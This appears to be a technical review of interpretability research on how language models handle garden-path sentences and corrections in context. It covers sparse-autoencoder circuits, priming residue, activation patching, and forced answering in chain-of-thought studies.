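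Distance measures how much two states differ, not in what way, so a large distance from the control is not evidence that a model holds both readings. A model that had committed entirely to the first reading would also be far from the control. A small distance can also mislead. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words with several meanings in three models of up to 32 billion parameters. The states for different meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and partly converged in the late ones, while the next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the late differences between states still determined the output, even though the similarity measure detected them less well.

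### Splitting a hidden state into features

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, objected that the parser probe assumes a mechanism the network probably doesn't have. They instead broke the network's activity into parts without deciding beforehand what the parts should be, then checked which ones affected the network's prediction of the next word. Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to unrelated things. Researchers had found one in BERT that responds to sentences about the meaning of songs, objects in containers and historical dates.

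A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such activity as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is the activation of one feature. If x is the vector that some part of the language model outputs for a token, the encoder computes the features f, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct x:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are matrices, b_e and b_d are vectors of constants, and all four come from training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of W_d is a direction in the space of x, and the reconstruction x̂ is b_d plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, typically:

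‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The penalty encourages the autoencoder to describe each token with a few features, and a larger λ leaves fewer active. In practice, many of these features respond to one recognizable thing.

The next step is to find the features that matter. For the opening "After the politician signed the bill", a comma as the next token fits the first reading and "was" fits the correct one. Hanna and Mueller therefore measured the model's preference as

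m = P(continuation that fits the first reading) − P(continuation that fits the correct reading)

A feature's effect is the change in m when its activation drops to zero. Testing tens of thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so they estimated the effect from the slope of m:

estimated effect = a × (average slope of m between activation 0 and activation a)

Here a is the feature's actual activation. The slope at a can be misleading on its own, because a feature may be so active that a slight change has no effect even though removing it would have a large one. They therefore used slopes from several points between 0 and a.

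The features with estimated effects above a threshold form a circuit, a simplified diagram of how the model chooses the next word. Each feature is a node, and an edge joins two features if the activation of one strongly affects the other. Hanna and Mueller labelled every feature in their main circuits by hand after reading the passages of ordinary text in which it was most active.

### Subject and object detectors

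Hanna and Mueller did most of their analysis on Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and repeated much of it on Google's Gemma-2-2b, which has over two billion. They adapted 24 sentences of each standard construction from Huang and colleagues' benchmark, but left MV/RR out of the main circuit analysis because neither of the two continuations they had chosen was likely. The NP/Z circuit had 65 features and the NP/S circuit had 155.

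Most of these features were in the earliest layers and only detected a particular word. The later layers had features that responded to grammatical roles.

| Layer | Where the feature is active | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The word "the" | Neither, though it still affects the preference |
| 3 | Subjects of clauses that complete a verb, as in "determine if a complaint has merit" | The correct reading of NP/S |
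| 4 | Objects and nouns in prepositional phrases | The first reading of NP/Z and NP/S |
| 4 | Words that could end a subordinate clause | In NP/Z, the first reading if active at "bill", the correct one if active at "signed" |

The labels alone don't show that the model relies on these features, so Hanna and Mueller changed the features' activations. In NP/Z sentences, where Pythia preferred the first reading, they set the subject detectors to 2.0 at the final noun and the object detectors to zero. They also turned the end-of-clause detectors on at the verb and off at the noun. The model then preferred "was". In NP/S sentences, where it had preferred "was", they turned on the object detectors and turned off both the subject detectors and features that detect verbs followed by a clause. This preference also reversed. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect in either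 construction.

This is much better evidence than the earlier studies had, because the researchers knew what each feature responded to and correctly predicted the direction of the change. The intervention is still forceful, since an activation of 2.0 is several times the average for such features in these sentences. The experiment therefore shows that the features can determine the next word, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at their normal strength.

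Hanna and Mueller report the same reversals on a larger set of what they count as 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences. However, the benchmark has only 24 sets of sentences per construction and about 8,000 observations per condition, so the larger test probably repeated the same few sentences hundreds of times. If so, it adds little evidence that the features generalize.

In Gemma, the intervention also reversed the preference in NP/Z sentences. The NP/S result is less convincing. The probability of "was" fell to about one in a billion, which made a period, which fits the first reading, more likely than "was". But the probability of a period rose only from 0.0005 to 0.4 percent, and nearly all of the probability was on other words, which may or may not fit the first reading.

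The choice of continuations also affects which reading a model seems to prefer. Pythia and Gemma preferred the correct reading in NP/S sentences by this measure, whereas nearly three-quarters of the NP/S completions from Aina and Linzen's GPT-2 followed the first reading. These results come from different models and different measures. Comparing a period with "was" after "The guitarist knew the song" misses many other ways to continue the first reading, such as "by heart".

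### Evidence that both are active at once

If a network follows one reading at a time, only the features for that reading should be active before the disambiguating word. Hanna and Mueller checked the features they could interpret in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia. In both constructions, each reading's features had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of them were active. An autoencoder's features are off for most text, so this much activity is meaningful.

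The network must have activated both first-reading and correct-reading features in at least some sentences, because both average shares exceeded half. If it had activated only one kind in each sentence, the two shares, averaged across all the sentences, could have added up to no more than 100 percent.

The result is partly circular. The circuit contains only features with a large estimated effect, and an inactive feature has an estimated effect of zero, so every feature in the circuit must have been active in at least some of these sentences. It is more informative that the search found recognizable features for both readings, since it could have found features for only one.

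Hanna and Mueller also trained Eisape and colleagues' parser probe on Pythia. For NP/Z sentences, the probe favored linking the noun to the verb, as in the first reading. For NP/S sentences, it favored leaving them unlinked. In both cases it also gave the other parse moderate probability in every layer except the last, where the probe worked badly. They took this as further evidence that Pythia holds both readings at once.

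Their own control weakens that conclusion. They replaced the verb with one that allowed only one reading, such as "rejected" or "arrived" in place of "signed", and the probe usually still gave some probability to the impossible parse. So some of the apparent uncertainty comes from the probe rather than the network, though it's hard to say how much. Still, the probe seems to use some of the same information that the network uses to predict the next word. In layers 3 and 4, between 35 and 45 percent of the circuit's features were also among those that most affected the probe, when almost none would be expected by chance.

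There is fairly good evidence that two readings are partly active in Pythia. This fits better with a network that reweights its readings than with one that holds a single reading and has to build the other from scratch.

### Neither repair nor reanalysis

Hanna and Mueller then asked what happens to these features once the sentence has ruled out the first reading. They based their test on the old debate over whether human readers repair or reanalyze. By their definition, a model repairs if its later computation uses features it computed earlier for a particular reading, such as the subject and object detectors. It reanalyzes if it uses only neutral features, such as word detectors, perhaps building new grammatical features later in the text.

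The test used two comprehension questions about each sentence, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, a model should answer "yes" when asked if the boy smiled and "no" when asked if he fed the chicken. Pythia scored 50 percent because it tended to give the same answer to every question. Gemma scored 83.3 percent on NP/S and 70.9 percent on NP/Z, so the rest of the test used Gemma alone.

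These scores combine questions about the main clause with questions about the first reading. If Gemma got every main-clause question right, a total of 70.9 percent would mean it answered only 42 percent of the NP/Z questions about the first reading correctly. The score therefore doesn't show that Gemma usually reached the correct reading, and the explanation of its answers may partly explain its failures.

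The researchers built a new circuit for these answers and compared it with the one for the next word. Of all the features in either circuit, 0 percent were in both for NP/S and 0.2 percent for NP/Z. Turning the old subject and object detectors up or down also changed Gemma's accuracy very little. The features with the most influence on the answers were unrelated to either parse, and many promoted "yes" or "no". Those that promoted "yes" were often active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

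So Gemma appeared neither to repair its first analysis nor to build a new grammatical one. Hanna and Mueller consider this closer to reanalysis, since the model doesn't use the old features, but different from what people are thought to do. They add that they can't rule out a reanalysis circuit that their method missed.

Half of the correct answers were "no", so pushing every answer toward "yes" could not have produced a score of 83.3 percent. Something in the network must distinguish the questions, whether a parse or a cruder cue such as which words appear next to each other. A feature that pushes every answer toward "yes" can have a large estimated effect on the difference between "yes" and "no" without explaining why the model answers two questions differently. The search may therefore have ranked such features above the ones that distinguish the questions.

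A further test removed the ten features that most favored each reading, and the results were mixed. Removing features from the NP/Z circuit changed the NP/Z score by at most one question out of 48. Removing features from the MV/RR circuit had a larger effect on the NP/Z questions. Accuracy fell from 70.9 to 60.4 percent without the features that favor the correct reading, and rose to 79.2 percent without those that favor the first reading. Both changes are in the direction expected if the answers depend on grammatical features. However, they amount to only five and four questions, and it is odd that features from a different construction matter more than those from the same one.

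The test also covers only one use of the earlier analysis. Ding later patched hidden states and found that a model still uses the noun phrase's states when it processes text after a garden path.

### How much of the mechanism the circuits capture

A circuit is useful to the extent that it behaves like the whole model. Researchers check this by turning off all the features outside it and measuring its faithfulness:

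faithfulness = (m with the circuit alone − m with no features) / (m with the full model − m with no features)

For this check, m is the difference between the two continuations' raw scores, before the model converts them to probabilities, and the ratio is averaged over sentences. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. Pythia's NP/S circuit scored 0.20, about a fifth of that preference. Its NP/Z circuit scored 3.48, which is also a failure because the circuit's preference is more than three times as strong as the full model's. The circuit probably lacks many features that counter this preference, and Hanna and Mueller suspect that these features favor the first reading. Gemma's circuits, with 179 and 182 features, scored only 0.07 for NP/S and 0.23 for NP/Z.

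The interventions worked whether or not the circuits were complete, but these figures do weaken negative conclusions. If the NP/S circuit accounts for 7 percent of Gemma's preference, its lack of overlap with the question circuit is weak evidence about the features behind the other 93 percent.

Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Hanna and Mueller tried automatic labelling, but it tended to describe features by their vocabulary or topic and miss their grammar. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a newer method, in which a language model labels and groups the features in a similar kind of diagram. The paper covers only one model and 15 reference diagrams, so it is too early to say whether the method would recognize an end-of-clause detector.

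The autoencoders may also be badly suited to sentences whose structure changes partway through. In *Priors in Time*, which Mueller co-wrote, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard training objective treats the features active at one word as unrelated to those at the next. They propose splitting each hidden state into a part predictable from the earlier states and a part that is new. They tested this in Gemma-2-2B by grouping the words of "The old man the boat" by the similarity of their features. The groups matched the misleading reading when the features came from a standard autoencoder, and the correct reading, with "man" as the verb, when they came from the predictable part.

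If this is right, a standard autoencoder can make a network look more committed to its first reading than it is. The main quantitative evidence is that the predictable part changed little between 50 garden paths and 50 controls such as "The sailors man the boat", while the standard features changed a lot. But a representation that ignored the ambiguity would also change little. Lubana and colleagues did not intervene on the garden-path sentences to see whether the predictable part affects what the model writes next.

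No one seems to have repeated the circuit analysis in a larger model, and in October 2026 Ding still described it as a result about small models. Ding's experiments, which include patching and probing, cover models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they examine how an abandoned reading affects later text and don't rebuild the circuits. Hanna and Mueller expect transformers in general to have similar mechanisms. That is plausible for features as basic as subject and object detectors, but Pythia couldn't answer the comprehension questions, and a model that can answer them may use its features differently.

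### Representing a conflict without recognizing it

A network can represent two readings without representing that only one of them can be true. In the invented example of the deer, the probabilities of the two readings add up to one, so evidence for the subject reading is also evidence against the object reading. Features aren't constrained this way, so a subject detector and an object detector can both be active at "the deer", each making certain next words more likely, without anything in the network marking the two readings as incompatible. Hanna and Mueller draw this distinction and leave open whether models recognize ambiguity.

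Other evidence suggests that recognition is harder for models. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), most of the models tested had difficulty identifying ambiguous sentences when asked. The hidden states of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences formed clusters, but the researchers found no single direction that marked ambiguity. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most, so they could have missed a weaker signal.

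The distinction matters for revision because a model that treats the readings as rivals should weaken the first reading as it strengthens the correct one. The interventions on Pythia and Gemma can't show whether this happens, because the researchers set the subject and object detectors by hand at the same time. Researchers could test this more directly by turning up only the subject detectors and measuring whether the object detectors in later layers become less active. Hanna and Mueller included edges between features in their circuits but did not test what those edges do, including whether any lets one reading suppress the other.

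## What an abandoned reading does to later text

If nothing in a network suppresses the first reading when the sentence rules it out, that reading may keep affecting what the model writes next. Comprehension questions can't test this, because they are about the garden-path sentence itself. In October 2026, Ding measured how a garden-path sentence changes a model's handling of the next, unrelated sentence, adapting the priming method from *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*. Ding tested 24 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

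### Isolating the first reading

The model first reads a complete sentence, called the prime, and then the start of another, called the target, such as "While the nurse washed". If the reading in which the man hunts the deer still has some influence, the model should be more inclined to give "washed" an object too. Ding measured this inclination by comparing the probabilities of two strings:

L = ln P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − ln P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

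The two strings differ only in where the comma falls. In the first, the nurse washes the baby, and in the second, "the baby" begins a new clause. L is therefore the log-odds of treating "the baby" as an object. It is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms, and a rise of 0.7 nats doubles the odds.

Comparing L after the garden path with L after the comma version isn't enough, because a model that has just read a sentence with a missing comma may leave out the next comma too. That would raise L however the model interpreted the deer. Ding therefore added primes whose verb cannot take an object, and a prime in which the noun really is the object.

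| Prime | Example |
|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. |
| Comma version | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Intransitive | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| Intransitive with comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |
| True object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. |

The residue, meaning the influence of the abandoned reading on later text, is a difference between two differences:

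residue = (L after garden path − L after intransitive) − (L after comma version − L after intransitive with comma)

Neither prime in the first bracket has a comma, so a general habit of omitting commas cancels out. The bracket still includes every difference between "hunted" and "slept", including the fact that "hunted" often has an object. The second bracket measures the same difference between the verbs when a comma prevents the first reading. Subtracting it leaves only what depends on the combination of a missing comma and a verb that allows an object, the conditions under which the first reading arises.

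In an invented example, L averages 1.9 after the garden path, 0.9 after the intransitive prime, 0.4 after the comma version and 0.1 after the intransitive prime with a comma. The residue is (1.9 − 0.9) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 0.7 nats. If L is 2.2 after the true object, the same calculation gives (2.2 − 0.9) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 1.0, so the abandoned reading has 70 percent of the effect of a real one. Subtracting only the comma version from the garden path would give 1.5 nats, more than twice the residue.

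### A residue in every model

On the main set of 93 NP/Z garden paths, the residue averaged 0.72 nats across 22 models, enough to double the odds of an object. That is 76 percent of the effect of a true object. The residue was positive in all 22 models and distinguishable from zero in all but Pythia-160M. Each prime came before 78 to 92 different targets that shared no content words with it, so the models weren't just repeating vocabulary.

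| Garden-path sentences | Models with a positive residue | Typical size (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 93 NP/Z, main set | 22 of 22 | 0.72 (mean) |
| 48 NP/Z, held out | 22 of 22 | 0.36 (median) |
| 42 NP/Z, from Christianson and colleagues | 24 of 24 | 1.05 (median) |
| 64 NP/S | 19 of 22 | 0.03 (pooled) |

Ding chose the formula after seeing results from the first two models, so the held-out sentences are a fairer test than the main set. The residue may be smaller there because half of the held-out sentences use verbs of the "washed" type, after which the models expect an object less. The NP/S figure is tiny, but the targets were all NP/Z fragments, and even a true object in an NP/S sentence moved them by only 0.03 to 0.20 nats.

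The residue doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger. On the main set, it was 0.16 nats in the smallest GPT-2, 1.16 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.52 in Llama-3.1-70B.

The formula doesn't remove the effect of every punctuation habit. A model might learn from the prime that this writer omits commas only after verbs that can take objects. Ding tested this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which has the same verb and missing comma as the garden path, but "they" can't be an object. A punctuation habit should have the same effect after both sentences. But the garden path raised L by 0.47 nats more than the "they" sentence, again after subtracting the matching intransitive primes. About two-thirds of the residue depends on a noun that could be an object. Ding attributes the rest to the model predicting an object after "hunted" whether or not one follows, though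 a punctuation habit could account for some of it.

Another possibility is that the string "hunted the deer" primes "washed the baby" regardless of the grammar around it. The passive sentence "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same string, but "the deer" can't be the object of "hunted". In the median model, this sentence left only 12 percent as much residue as the garden path, but the share was 45 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. Ding says the controls rule out string overlap. That is fair for the typical model, but in these three, much of the residue may come from a few adjacent words that look like a verb and its object.

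Traces of the abandoned reading also appear in text that the models write freely. Ding had 12 models complete fragments such as "While the nurse washed", using about 57,000 prompts for each model. The garden path raised the share of completions with an object by an average of 5.0 percentage points, measured by the same double difference. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 models under the coding rules fixed in advance, and in all 12 under a refined version of those rules.

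### An adaptation in the opposite direction

Results were much less uniform on a second measure, which used surprisal instead of comma placement. Ding gave the model a target that is itself a garden path, "While the nurse washed the baby cried", and measured the surprisal of "cried", which should be higher if the prime has made the model expect objects. The residue averaged only 0.05 nats, and was significantly positive in five models and significantly negative in four.

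Two theories of priming in people suggest why. Under residual activation, a structure stays active for a while after use, so its effect should grow with how strongly the reader built it. Under error-driven learning, readers who predict wrongly shift their expectations toward what happened, so the effect should grow with the size of the error. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, found that less expected primes also influence language models more, and took this as a sign that models learn from their context in the error-driven way. With most primes, both theories predict more of the structure the reader has just seen, but their predictions differ for garden-path sentences. Residual activation should favor the object reading, while error-driven learning should favor the correct reading, because the error occurs when the object reading fails.

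Ding estimated the strength of the first reading from how much more strongly the model predicts "the" than a comma after "hunted", and the size of the error from the garden-path effect at "ran". The two are only weakly related across sentences, so a regression can separate their influence. In all 22 models, a stronger prediction of an object went with a larger residue on both measures. A larger error went with a smaller residue on the surprisal measure in 21 of the 22 models, but with a larger residue on L in most of them. The adaptation therefore shows up mainly in how the models process a later garden path and much less in where they put a comma.

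Sentences with large errors may differ from others in many ways, so in a further experiment Ding kept the opening up to "the deer" fixed and varied only what came next. This made the first reading equally strong each time. More surprising disambiguating words again reduced the residue in the three models where the regression had suggested an adaptation, but made no difference in the other two. Surprising words later in the sentence also had little effect.

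The matching experiment on the strength of the first reading failed. It put a sentence such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn" before the prime to make the model expect an object more strongly. Ding had decided beforehand that the test would count only if the expectation rose in more than 70 percent of the sentence families, but it rose in 48 to 64 percent, depending on the model. In another planned test, on the held-out sentences, the strength of the first reading was linked as expected to the residue on the surprisal measure in only 6 of 15 models, and to the error in 9. Among other constructions, neither link appeared for NP/S garden paths, and only the link with the error appeared for MV/RR. The existence of a residue is well established, but what determines its size is less certain.

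The adaptation also affects what models write, enough to reverse the result of the original human experiment. In that experiment, people gave the new verb an object more often after the garden path than after the comma version. Ding predicted the same for models, but in this simple comparison only 4 of 12 models reliably did so. Seven of the 8 Llama and Qwen models showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, the garden path lowered the share of completions with an object by 17.6 percentage points.

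Models often follow a garden-path sentence with another one, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". These made up as many as 29 percent of a model's completions after a garden-path sentence, against 0.2 to 2.4 percent after the same sentence with a comma. The verb has no object in these completions, so they count as evidence against a lingering effect of the abandoned reading. The human participants spoke their completions aloud and had no punctuation to imitate.

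When Ding left these completions out, the simple comparison became positive in all 12 models, with a median of 10 points. That figure is probably too high. Every completion left out lacked an object, so leaving them out automatically raises the share that has one. The double difference of 5.0 points is more trustworthy. It is close to the 4.5 points in people, but the two numbers come from different calculations.

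### Where later text finds the first reading

The model computes its hidden states for "the deer" under the first reading, before it reaches the disambiguating word, whereas those for "ran into the woods" can reflect the correct reading. When the model reaches the sentence about the nurse, it can attend to either. Ding used activation patching in nine models to find out which of them carries the residue:

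1. Run the comma version and save the states of "the deer" at every layer. The comma has already made the deer a subject, so these states belong to the correct reading.
2. Run the garden path normally and keep all its states.
3. Run the garden path again, but overwrite the states of "the deer" at every layer with the saved ones, and let the model recompute "ran into the woods" from there.
4. Present the sentence about the nurse with a mixture of states from the two garden-path runs. To test the noun phrase, use the altered states for "the deer" and the original ones for everything else. To test the main clause, use the altered states for "ran into the woods" and the original ones for "the deer".
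5. Do the same with the two intransitive primes and subtract the result, which removes any effect of bringing in information about the comma.

If the first reading influences later text through the model's states at "the deer", changing those states should remove the influence, while changing only the main clause should leave it in place.

| Model | Residue left after replacing "the deer" | Residue left after replacing "ran into the woods" |
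|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% |
| All nine models, pooled | 37% | 101% |

In the two largest models, replacing "the deer" removes almost all of the residue, though the uncertainty ranges allow for as much as 21 and 22 percent remaining. The main clause is more recent and can encode the correct reading, yet replacing it leaves the residue intact or makes it larger. The increase would make sense if the main clause carries the adaptation that offsets some of the residue. Its replacement comes from a run in which the deer was a subject all along, so there was no error to learn from and there is less to offset the residue. The surprisal measure also fits this explanation, since replacing "the deer" lowered the residue in all nine models and replacing the main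 clause raised it in all nine.

Overwriting states could reduce the residue just by damaging the sentence. As a control, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with states that also came from the object reading but were computed after an irrelevant opening sentence. Between 70 and 111 percent of the residue remained, so changing the reading matters much more than the replacement itself.

In three models, Ding also varied the layer at which the replacement began, leaving the layers below it with their original states for "the deer".

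| Replacement begins | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first layer | 28% | 40% | 14% |
| A quarter of the way up | 51% | 56% | 22% |
| Halfway up | 107% | 106% | 44% |
| Three quarters of the way up | 101% | 102% | 104% |

The percentages again show the residue left. Changing the upper half of the network had no effect in Llama and Mistral, and changing the top quarter had no effect in Qwen. Whatever information from "the deer" affects later text is therefore already in place by the middle of the network in Llama and Mistral, and by three quarters of the way up in Qwen.

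The object reading thus becomes fixed early in two senses. The states of "the deer" contain it before the model processes "ran", and no later word can change those states. Within those states, later text depends on the lower and middle layers, not the upper ones. The evidence on depth comes from only three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it doesn't show at which layer the network first favors that reading or whether the upper layers also contain it.

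It is less clear how the states encode the reading. A probe trained to distinguish objects from subjects in sentences without commas was right 96 to 99 percent of the time on noun phrases that follow a comma, so the states do contain the noun's grammatical role. But when Ding pushed the states along a single direction from object toward subject, this removed more of the residue than random directions did in only three of seven models. The network probably spreads the role over several directions.

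### Residue and wrong answers

Residue is distinct from lingering misinterpretation. Models answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" more often after the garden path than after the comma version, but the sentences that produce more wrong answers do not tend to leave more residue. Ding compared the two measures across Christianson's sentences in the ten models that could answer control questions correctly, and the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Noisy measurement is unlikely to explain these weak correlations, because each measure gave consistent results when Ding split the data in half (reliabilities of 0.77 to 0.98).

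A model can therefore answer a question about the deer correctly while the first reading still influences the next sentence. This also helps reconcile the patching results with Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma hardly used the features that had represented the two readings when it answered comprehension questions. Answering a question and continuing a text may use different parts of what the model has stored.

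### A meeting moved from Thursday to Monday

People often correct a language model by telling it the right answer, which leaves the wrong one in the conversation. Ding tested nine models on 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Each text ended with "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding measured how probable "Thursday" was relative to "Monday" as the next word. In the control, the first sentence was "The dinner is on Thursday", so "Thursday" appeared equally often but not as the day of the meeting.

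In eight of the nine models, the old value still had a pull of 0.6 to 2.3 nats compared with the control, which multiplies the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by roughly two to ten. This measure doesn't support Ding's conclusion that these models "still prefer" a value after its correction. If "Monday" were a thousand times likelier than "Thursday" in the control, a tenfold increase in the odds of "Thursday" would still leave "Monday" a hundred times likelier.

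The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which moved away from the old value by 2.2 nats. Before instruction tuning, the same model had a pull of 1.35 nats toward the old value, so instruction tuning can evidently reverse the effect. It doesn't always, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pull of 1.8 nats.

To trace how "Thursday" reaches the answer, Ding prevented some tokens from attending to others. In six models, the pull remained when only the answer was blocked from attending to the old statement, but vanished or nearly vanished when all later tokens were blocked. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, blocking only the answer left 110 percent of the pull, while blocking all later tokens left 12 percent. In these models, the old value must have reached the answer indirectly, through tokens in between that had attended to it, possibly including those of the correction. In the other three models, blocking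 only the answer halved or removed the pull, so the answer apparently took the old value directly from the original statement, as later text does with "the deer".

The evidence for this direct route is inconsistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, 16 percent of the pull remained when only the answer lost access to the old statement, but 113 percent remained when every later token did. Blocking every later token should have eliminated the pull, so the blocking probably had side effects. In Qwen2.5-32B, the pull was small, and blocking the answer's access reversed its direction and tripled its size. Llama-3.1-70B gives the clearest result, with 48 percent of the pull remaining when only the answer lost access and none remaining when every later token did.

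A planned test of the mechanism also failed. Ding replaced the old statement's states with states computed after the label "Mistake:" and expected the pull to shrink, but 72 to 113 percent of it remained. This led to the view that different models carry an old value in different ways.

### Appending a correction or removing the error

Ding argues that appending a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the text it corrects. A correction gives the model new states to attend to but leaves the old ones unchanged, so the correction must outweigh the original text each time the model attends to earlier text.

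A simplified one-layer transformer from Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, makes the competition explicit. In it, the probability of copying a value equals the attention that the value receives. If the current value has attention score s and the old ones have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, then:

P(current value) = exp(s) / [exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …]

If the current value scores one point higher than each old value, it is selected 73 percent of the time against one old value but only 40 percent against four, even though its score is the same. Appending a correction adds a term to the softmax sum, while deleting an old value removes one.

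As this predicts, models sometimes answer with a value that later text has replaced. When Guo and colleagues repeatedly reassigned a variable and asked for its latest value, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were earlier values of the same variable. The model was nearly perfect on equally long texts without reassignments. In a separate test on dialogues, when the model answered with an old value, a probe could usually still read the current one from the hidden states. But an update weakens the old value's influence. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) reports that, in eight models, blocking attention to the place where a value first appeared reduced the preference for that value by 14.66 log-probability units when it was still current and by 6.31 when a later turn had replaced it.

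Ding's patching is a kind of removal that can't be done by editing a conversation. Other studies have compared appending and removing in the text itself. In *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), models attempted problems with or without an incorrect draft solution in the prompt. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one incorrect draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 52 to 18 percent, even though the researchers instructed the model to check the draft first. Across models and tasks, accuracy generally still fell substantially when the researchers stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong. In an arithmetic puzzle where they could compare solutions step by step, attempts made with the wrong draft also resembled it more than attempts made without it did.

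Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after judging a draft incorrect. The draft stayed in the context, so the model had to ignore it. Its accuracy on the competition problems rose from 18 to 41 percent, still below the 52 percent it reached without seeing the draft.

Stronger models lose much less accuracy. On the same ten problems, the draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy by less than one point and left Gemini 3 Pro's unchanged. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced their earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and they were much more accurate at turn 100 when the history was fully corrected. But models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier errors.

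The newest systems still fail when the history is complicated enough. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, but both answered all 40 correctly when given only a summary of the current state. Most of this gap may come from the difficulty of following the operations rather than from the outdated values, since the summary removes both.

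How much it helps to remove an error also depends on the model and on what else is removed with it. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models to accept a false answer and then asked the original question again. Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases with the whole conversation in view, and in 42 when only the question and a neutral acknowledgment came before. When the researchers deleted the pressure but kept the model's original correct answer, Llama was right in only 23 cases, so deleting the false claims can't account for the whole improvement. The Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no reliable difference between the full and neutral histories.

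Appending can also work very well. When Guo and colleagues added a reminder of the current value just before the question, accuracy rose from 41 to 99 percent in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 42 to 65 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Redirecting Llama's attention from the old values to the current one raised its accuracy to 89 percent. Telling a model to disregard earlier values is less promising, since one such instruction made GPT-4.1-mini worse in *Unable to Forget* (2025).

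Ding suggests that the persistence of old states may help explain why models rarely retract wrong answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found a different cause. A model fails to retract an answer when its internal states still represent that answer as correct. Such a model has not abandoned its answer, whereas the old states persist from readings the model has already abandoned.

Someone, or the model itself, has to identify an error before it can be removed, and a mistake in identifying it can hurt performance. After Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over, it did notably worse when the draft in its context was correct.

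## When a chain of thought settles on its answer

A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, can contain something close to a garden path. The model makes an early guess, a later step turns up a conflict, and the final answer shows whether the model revised that guess. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, working on a competition geometry problem. The model calculated a quadrilateral's area as 624, although the problem gives it as 288. It identified the conflict, attributed it to wrong coordinates, and eventually reached the right answer.

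The comparison has limits. In a reading experiment, the researcher writes the sentence, so every reader meets the disambiguating word at a known point. A reasoning model writes the text itself, and often nothing from outside contradicts a wrong guess, so the model meets a contradiction only if it writes the step that exposes one. The wrong area was discovered because the problem happened to state the right one. But the model can explore alternatives, such as trying a second method or working backwards from its guess, which a reader of a fixed sentence cannot do. A chain of thought also has no ready-made control sentence, since nobody knows what the same chain would have looked like without the early guess.

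### Forced answering

Researchers use forced answering to find out when a model forms a guess and whether the guess changes. They cut off a copy of the chain of thought at some point and make the model answer immediately. They repeat this at many points to get a series of answers leading up to the final one.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made early use of the method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether the reasoning contributes to the answer or only justifies one that the model would have given anyway. For each problem in eight multiple-choice tasks, they sampled 100 chains from a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, made the model answer at each cut, and checked how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full chain.

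The results varied widely by task. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. When the model was made to answer the algebra problems early, its answer seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences of the reasoning. How much the answer depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 percent, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra.

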